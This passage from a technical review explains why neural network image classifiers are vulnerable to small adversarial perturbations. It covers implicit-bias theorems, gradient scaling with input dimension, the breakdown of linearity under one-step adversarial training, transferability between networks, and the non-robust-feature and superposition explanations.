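where τ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. If the rarer label makes up a share c of the examples, a single vector proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with a length of order √(d/n)/c, flips every training example. The attacker subtracts it from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to the others. Yet a robust network exists for the same data, with one neuron per example, and it withstands changes of order √d.

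For random inputs on the sphere, the condition allows the number of training examples n to grow almost as fast as √d, which gives perturbations of order d^(1/4) up to logarithmic factors. This allows only about five examples at d = 784 and about 40 at d = 150,528. To test larger training sets, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random labels, for d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest, and perturbations along a single direction, much shorter than √d, flipped the classification of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

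### How many small effects add up

The reason lies in one of the KKT conditions. If neuron j has output weight vⱼ and bias bⱼ, its weight vector must be

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) xᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. When the neuron's output weight vⱼ is positive, inputs labelled +1 enter the sum with a plus sign and inputs labelled −1 with a minus sign. The signs are reversed when vⱼ is negative. Moving against Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ therefore lowers the value of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the value of every neuron with a negative one. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the overlaps between them are too small to reverse this effect.

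A rough calculation gives the perturbation's length. With equal numbers of each label, the neurons with negative output weights must together produce about −1 on each of the n/2 negative examples. Since ‖xᵢ‖² = d, each of these examples appears in the neurons' combined weights with a coefficient of about 1/d. Subtracting η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from an input raises the neurons' combined response by about ηn/2, so η = 2/n is enough to cancel an output of 1. The vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ has length about √(nd), so the perturbation has length about 2√(d/n). Some of the neurons with negative output weights may be inactive at first, so the proof adds a short initial move to bring them to their activation threshold.

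### From training examples to clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the vulnerability theorem from training examples to new inputs by replacing each example with a Gaussian cluster. The k cluster centres have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each cluster has one label. The training set needs about k log²d examples, enough to include some from each cluster.

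Gradient flow then finds a network that is accurate on new inputs but not robust. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the network's label for nearly all new inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases is also accurate, and it withstands perturbations of size √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even giving each input the label of its nearest training example is much more robust than using the trained network.

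Frei and colleagues train both layers and all the biases. As in the earlier theorem, the result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided that gradient flow reaches a training loss below 1/n. However, it requires demanding conditions on the data. With exactly orthogonal centres and clusters of radius about 1, the theorem allows two clusters at d = 784 and 309 at d = 150,528. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in each entry, the theorem does not allow even one cluster at d = 150,528.

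The perturbation is proportional to Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ is its label. It depends only on the data distribution, so the same vector works against every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. This explains how perturbations can transfer between networks. The random model does not explain transfer, and neither does the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, because their attack uses leftover random weights.

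### Comparison with random networks

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, give a simple model of the trained network that makes the size of the perturbation exact. Their cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1. The model has two neurons, and each neuron's weight vector is the sum of the centres of one class:

f(x) = σ(u₊·x) − σ(u₋·x).

At a centre labelled +1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. An attacker can subtract 1/k times each centre labelled +1 from the input and add 1/k times each centre labelled −1. Both terms then equal the share of clusters labelled −1, so the output is zero. This change has length 1/√k, because it consists of k perpendicular steps of length 1/k. A classifier that chooses the label of the nearest centre is much more robust, since an attacker has to move the input halfway to a centre with the other label, a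 distance of √2/2.

| Orthogonal clusters | Averaging network | Nearest-centre rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 71% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |
| 784 | 3.6% | 71% |
| 150,528 | 0.26% | 71% |

The percentages are distances relative to the norm of an input at a cluster centre. The median for the random linear classifier is 2.4% at d = 784 and 0.17% at d = 150,528. An averaging network becomes this fragile only if there are about as many clusters as input dimensions. With fewer clusters, training makes the network more robust than it was at random initialization, but still far less robust than it could be.

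The space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions, so it has room for at most 3,072 orthogonal centres, which gives a distance of 1.8%. Averaging orthogonal clusters therefore cannot explain the most extreme cases on its own, such as the CIFAR-10 networks that failed at changes of about 0.02%.

### Why ReLU neurons learn averages

Frei and colleagues' theorem does not identify the function that the network learns. Min and Vidal conjectured that, when training starts from very small weights, it is close to the two-neuron average. In that case training has an early phase in which the neurons stay small and mostly change direction. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards

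Σₖ yₖμₖ · cos(μₖ, w)^(p−1),

where the sum runs over the centres that activate it and p = 1 for the ReLU. With p = 1, every active centre has the same weight, however close it is to the neuron's current direction. The neuron therefore turns towards the average of its class.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture for a similar model, with exactly orthogonal cluster centres and fixed output weights. The network is trained by ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from small random weights. After a finite number of steps, each neuron's weight vector is close to a weighted average of the centres, with nearly equal coefficients for the clusters of its class. The trained network fails at perturbations of order √(d/k), although there are networks for the same data that withstand perturbations of order √d.

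This result limits how much smaller starting weights can help. They remove the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues study, but Li and colleagues also assume small starting weights when they prove averaging. If the data lie in the span of the k centres, small starting weights protect the network against changes perpendicular to that span, but an attacker can still use the direction Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ within it.

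### Changing the activation or the labels

Replacing the ReLU can make training find the individual clusters. Min and Vidal use the polynomial ReLU

σ(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output times the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between w and x, so a neuron responds weakly unless w points in nearly the same direction as x. Early in training, if p is above 2, the centre closest to the neuron has the most influence on it. The neuron turns towards that centre, which increases the centre's influence further. At p = 2, the centres of the neuron's own class pull it exactly along its current direction, so they do not turn it.

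The same power weakens an attack that spreads a small change over many clusters. If each neuron points at a single centre, a shift of 1/k towards each opposing centre produces a response of only (1/k)^p from that centre's neuron. With k = 100 and p = 3, all the opposing neurons together contribute less than 0.0001, while the neuron for the correct centre still produces about 0.97.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of this, for training data consisting of the exact centres. They completed the proof in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). No classifier can withstand changes of length √2/2 on these data, because an attacker who can make changes that long causes an error rate at least as high as the share of clusters in the smaller class. For p > 2, gradient flow without adversarial training finds a network that withstands changes almost this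 long.

The theorem requires orthogonal cluster centres, very tight clusters and an equal number of training examples from each cluster. It also assumes that training minimises the squared loss and starts from small weights. At the start, the length of each neuron's input weight vector must equal the absolute value of its output weight, and the weights must satisfy a further condition. The width matters in this case because the robust network needs at least one neuron per cluster.

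Min and Vidal also ran an experiment with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to become robust, while the network with p = 3 came close to the limit. Adding depth or switching to tanh was not enough, so the robustness seems to come from the preference for nearby centres. Higher powers also worked better in their tests on image data, but a very high power makes the neurons' responses almost zero and stalls training.

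Li and colleagues keep the ReLU but train the network to predict which cluster an input came from, then use its k outputs to build a classifier for the original two classes. A neuron that averages a class responds equally to all of its clusters and cannot distinguish them, so the network has to learn the centres separately. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting two-class classifier withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible order. This method requires cluster labels, whereas a network with the polynomial ReLU finds the clusters from the two-class labels alone.

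### How quickly training reaches its limit

The theorems based on the KKT conditions describe the limit of infinitely long training, and training can approach this limit extremely slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a case in which the limit is robust. The network has one input and two ReLU neurons, and the training data are the points −1 and +1 with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points.

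They prove that gradient descent moves the boundary to 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Late in training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂),

where w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ are the neurons' weights and biases. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like log t. Halving the remaining error therefore takes the square of the number of steps.

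Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to converge no faster, since the same dynamics can arise in a small part of them. This expectation is plausible but unproven. A network can still be fairly robust while it is converging. If the numerator tends to 1 and the step size is 1, the boundary is at about 0.14 after 1,000 steps, so the network has 86% of the best possible robustness.

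The slow rate is a more serious problem for the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, which prove fragility only in the limit. In the two-neuron network, the training loss falls roughly like 1/t. Vardi and colleagues had to steadily increase the learning rate to train their networks to a loss below 10⁻³⁰. Li and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by proving averaging after a finite number of steps, but it requires small starting weights.

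## Do measurements on trained networks match the predictions?

The theorems about fully trained networks assume idealised data, but researchers can attack any real network and compare the results with the random model. After ordinary training, adversarial distances on handwritten digits are similar to the random model's or a few times larger, while on photographs they can be much smaller. Two findings have no counterpart in random networks: a perturbation made for one trained network often makes another misclassify, and adversarial training can make a network far more robust than a random one.

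### Distances before and after training

De Palma and colleagues attacked the same kind of small residual network before and after training. They trained it to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST and to separate two arbitrary groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. The trained networks' median ℓ1 distance was close to that of the random networks on MNIST, but smaller by a factor of about three on CIFAR-10.

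They suggest that training can easily place digits far from the boundary because digits all have a black background and fill the frame in the same way. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with 98.8% accuracy on training images and 82.5% on test images, so they may have relied on noise-like signals that are easy to disturb. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The random model also predicts that the share of inputs within a short distance t of the boundary grows in proportion to t, because the output is about equally likely to take any value near zero. De Palma and colleagues found this linear growth when they attacked trained networks on images of random pixels. On real images, it held only at intermediate distances. Fewer images than predicted lay very close to the boundary, because the trained networks usually classified real images with high confidence.

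Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to separate odd digits from even ones, with depths from 2 to 8 and 100 neurons in every hidden layer. They scaled each digit to norm 28 and attacked 1,000 examples by gradient descent. For most examples, a perturbation of a few units changed the network's prediction. Three units is 11% of the norm. The trained networks were somewhat more robust than the random linear classifier, for which the median perturbation needed is 0.67 units.

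Neither experiment varied the input dimension of the trained networks, so neither tests whether the 1/√d scaling holds after training. The predictions also disagree with measurements on some larger networks. On CIFAR-10, changes of about 0.02% of the input's norm fooled two ordinary networks on a quarter of the images. Flipping the random linear classifier's output in a quarter of draws takes a change of 0.57%, nearly 30 times as large.

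### Gradients grow with image size

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested how the input dimension d affects vulnerability. If an attacker can change every pixel by ε, the loss rises by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient. This increase grows like √d because standard starting weights shrink like 1/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that it grows in proportion to d.

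Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the √d growth for random ReLU networks with almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers. The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. These products are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add. A neuron with k inputs has weights of variance 2/k, and the ReLU blocks about half the signals, so each layer multiplies the total by k × 2/k × 1/2 = 1, whatever the architecture. The gradient's ℓ2 norm therefore does not depend on d, and if the pixels contribute equally, its ℓ1 norm grows like √d.

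To test whether this survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The input dimension d grew 64-fold, so the ℓ1 norm was predicted to grow eightfold. After training, the average norm still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth until it disappeared, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

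Copying pixels does not change the best achievable robustness, here or with the enlarged MNIST digits of Shafahi and colleagues, so the growth must come from the classifiers. The ordinary digit classifiers did even worse than the random model predicts. In that model, the ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example stays constant as d grows, but the larger digits were easier to fool at a fixed ℓ2 length.

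The leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied may be part of the reason. Images enlarged to 256 pixels per side lie in a subspace of at most 3,072 of the 196,608 input dimensions, and training a fully connected first layer would not change its weights in the other directions. But the networks in these experiments were convolutional, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

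Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, this time shrinking 256-pixel photographs instead of enlarging small ones, so the larger images contained real extra detail. Vulnerability still depended on dimension in much the same way. Adversarial training benefited from the extra detail, giving a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones.

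They also found that, during training, the loss gradient shrank on training images but grew on test images, and that the gap increased like √d. They suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training data. The loss gradients could also differ for a simpler reason, even if the network's output is equally steep at both kinds of image. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is the output's gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This factor is almost zero on a well-fitted training image and close to one on a test image that the network confidently gets wrong.

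### How linear are trained networks near their inputs?

The one-step theorems depend on an input gradient that hardly changes near the input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. An alignment of 1 means the gradient's direction doesn't change. The alignment was 0.85 for an untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel. They also proved that the alignment cannot fall below 0.5 in a random one-layer convolutional network with many filters and image patches, however strong the noise.

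*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared three versions of a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, and the third was trained only on unperturbed images, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

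| | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Normalised curvature | about 10,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Squared linearity error | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

Normalised curvature is the norm of the loss's second-derivative matrix divided by the length of the loss's gradient. It bounds how fast the gradient can change, relative to its length, as the input moves in any direction. In a random two-layer network with a smooth activation, the same ratio for the output is about 1/√d, or 0.003 at this dimension. The ordinary transformer's average is far from this value. The standard deviation is ten times the average, so a small share of the images probably accounts for most of it.

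The value of 2.2 for the robust networks is harder to interpret, because the loss is curved even when the output is linear. For a linear classifier w·x with logistic loss, the normalised curvature at a confidently correct input is close to ‖w‖. A network with almost linear output could therefore have a value of 2.2.

The linearity error in the last row is measured along random directions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues perturbed each image twice at random and compared the loss at a point between the two copies with the value on a straight line between the copies' losses. Even for the ordinary network, the average squared error of 0.0036 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.06 in the loss. The adversarially trained network's error is more than 400 times lower, but this does not show that its loss is straighter, because its average gradient is also about 90 times smaller. Dividing a function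 by 90 reduces its squared error by a factor of about 8,000 without changing its shape.

The gradient penalty is better evidence for the first-order explanation. It acts only on the gradient at unperturbed images, yet it gives over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier found that the average gradient norm almost completely determined a network's vulnerability on CIFAR-10, regardless of training method.

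The gradient penalty worked on a ResNet-50 with smooth activations but failed on one with ReLUs. ReLU kinks do little harm in a wide random network because the jumps in slope mostly cancel. Training under the penalty may instead arrange the kinks so that the gradient is small at the training images but large right next to them.

### When one-step attacks stop working

Networks trained against one-step attacks can lose their local linearity and then fail under stronger attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks of 8/255. Training worked for about 23 passes through the data. Then the network's accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under a 50-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero. The gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. One-step accuracy rose because the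 gradient had become useless to a one-step attacker, not because the network's boundary had moved away from the images.

The same collapse occurred in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, so it barely responded to smooth parts of an image but strongly amplified pixel noise. Most of its units were off on clean images, and a little noise switched on nearly half of them. By contrast, a change of length 1 switches only about 1% of the neurons in a random two-layer network at d = 784. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

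In this case, the trained weights differ from random ones. A Gaussian weight matrix with many more columns than rows has singular values that are all close to 1, so it amplifies no direction much more than another. The largest singular value of any matrix is at least the length of its longest row, so a filter that grows much larger than the others, as this one did, produces a singular value that a Gaussian matrix of the same overall size would almost never have. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so the cause there may be more spread out.

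Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked for the point within 8/255 of each training image where the loss differed most from its linear prediction. The difference was around 10 for networks trained against attacks with one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Adversarial training with four or more steps therefore brings networks closer to the local linearity of the random model, while training with one or two steps can destroy that linearity.

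Even multi-step training leaves some weaknesses that a weak attack misses. One of Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had 56.8% accuracy under a weak attack and 48.8% under their strongest. Adding a direct penalty on the linearity error reduced this gap from 8 points to 3. A similar penalty on gradient misalignment prevented the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reports that high linearity is not strictly necessary, since one-step training of a simple network avoided the collapse without it.

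### Random networks do not share perturbations

Take two random linear classifiers, f(x) = w·x and g(x) = v·x, with independent weights. The cosine of the angle between their gradients has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 at d = 784 and 0.0026 at d = 150,528. The shortest change that brings f to zero has a length of about |f(x)|, and it shifts g by about |f(x)| times this cosine. Since g(x) is itself of order 1, it rarely changes sign. The probability is about 0.25/√d:

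| | d = 784 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest change that flips f also flips g | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Change ten times as long also flips g | 8.5% | 0.7% |

Wide two-layer random ReLU networks behave nearly the same way, because their gradients at a fixed input are also almost independent Gaussian vectors.

An attacker who knows both networks has a much easier task. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that moving along the average of two perpendicular gradients attacks both models at once. For N random networks, the steps that fool each one are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their sum has a length of only about √N. Fooling 100 random networks together takes a change of length 10, or 2.6% of the input's norm at d = 150,528. One small perturbation can therefore fool many random networks, but the attacker has to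 see the weights of each one.

Trained networks have more similar gradients than random networks do. For one standard attack, *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.185 among the networks used to build the perturbation, and 0.024 between those networks and networks the attacker did not use. The lower value is still about nine times the random standard deviation at d = 150,528. For random networks, the average over many images and pairs of networks would be close to zero.

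A cosine of 0.024 between two networks' gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer when the networks are fragile. If the networks have similar outputs and gradient lengths, the attacker needs a step about 1/0.024, or 42, times the adversarial distance. For a network that fails at 0.02% of the input's norm, this step is still less than 1% of the norm. For random networks, the corresponding factor is about √d, and the step is as long as the input. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients almost perfectly predicted transfer among versions of a small digit classifier with different defences.

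Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the linearity of networks explains both vulnerability and transfer. Linearity alone does not explain transfer, because random networks are also almost linear near their inputs. Perturbations transfer only if the networks' gradients point in similar directions.

### Perturbations that teach

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks learn patterns in the data that do predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse. They call a function of the input a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and a robust feature if the correlation survives every permitted perturbation. Non-robust features are useful but not robust, and the weak entries in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are a simple example.

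Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features. They took each training image, chose a new label t, and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as t. They then trained a new network on these images with the new labels. To a person, nearly every image in this training set looks mislabelled. A picture of a dog, for example, may carry the label "cat". Finally, they tested the new network on ordinary images with correct labels:

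| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row reports the strictest test. When every dog image is relabeled "cat", the new network learns from the visible content to call dogs cats, which lowers its accuracy on the test set. It can classify test images correctly only by using what the perturbations added. With random new labels, a little information from robust features can leak into the training set, but Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Goh that this effect is small.

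Perturbations from an untrained network would fail this test, because a new network trained on them would do no better than chance on the original test set. The new network could learn the perturbations, since Zhang and colleagues showed that they are easy to separate by label. But they depend only on the random weights, and images of real cats do not contain the pattern that a random network happens to associate with "cat".

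The same idea explains transfer. If several networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images they made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

Not every adversarial example works like this. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks could not learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can also have other causes. Random networks are a clear case, since they are vulnerable without having learned any features.

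### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. The features then interfere, so an attacker can change one by making small changes to many others that overlap with it. In small models, Gorton and Lewis found that increasing superposition reduced robustness and that training for robustness reduced superposition. They also ran experiments on a ResNet-18.

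The superposition account predicts that adversarial examples transfer only between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. In synthetic experiments, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different models became more alike. Correlations in the input data constrained the arrangement, which may lead independently trained networks to similar arrangements. The paper describes superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The random linear classifier supports the claim that superposition is not necessary, because it is vulnerable with a single output and no features to pack together.

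The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so the network stores fewer features and they interfere less. On synthetic data with known features, adversarially trained models dropped exactly the non-robust ones. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism explains most of the robustness of large image classifiers.

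### How far adversarial training goes

A random linear classifier with d = 150,528 and input entries of −1 and +1 changes its prediction in about 98.5% of draws when an attacker may change every entry by one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. The ordinarily trained Swin transformer had 0% accuracy under attacks of the same size, so in this respect it was about as fragile as the random classifier.

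Adversarially trained networks can withstand much larger perturbations than the random linear classifier. The most robust ImageNet model in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' 2024 comparison, a larger Swin transformer, correctly classified 78.5% of unperturbed images and 59.6% of images under attacks that could change every pixel by up to four grey levels. Four grey levels is about 14 times the random linear classifier's median distance. In 2019, Qin and colleagues set a record of 47% accuracy under attacks of this size. Both accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a better attack might find more errors.

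In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write that neural networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, sampling the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust networks had sets of much higher dimension than the photographs.

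The sampling method affects how to read these numbers. Random noise already varies in every dimension, so if a small change to the noise is enough to reach any class, the resulting samples will also vary in every dimension. The same procedure would give nearly full dimension for a random linear classifier. A dimension close to 3,072 therefore mostly confirms that small changes can move noise into any class. The lower values for robust networks are more informative, because noise must change a lot before such a network confidently classifies it as an object.
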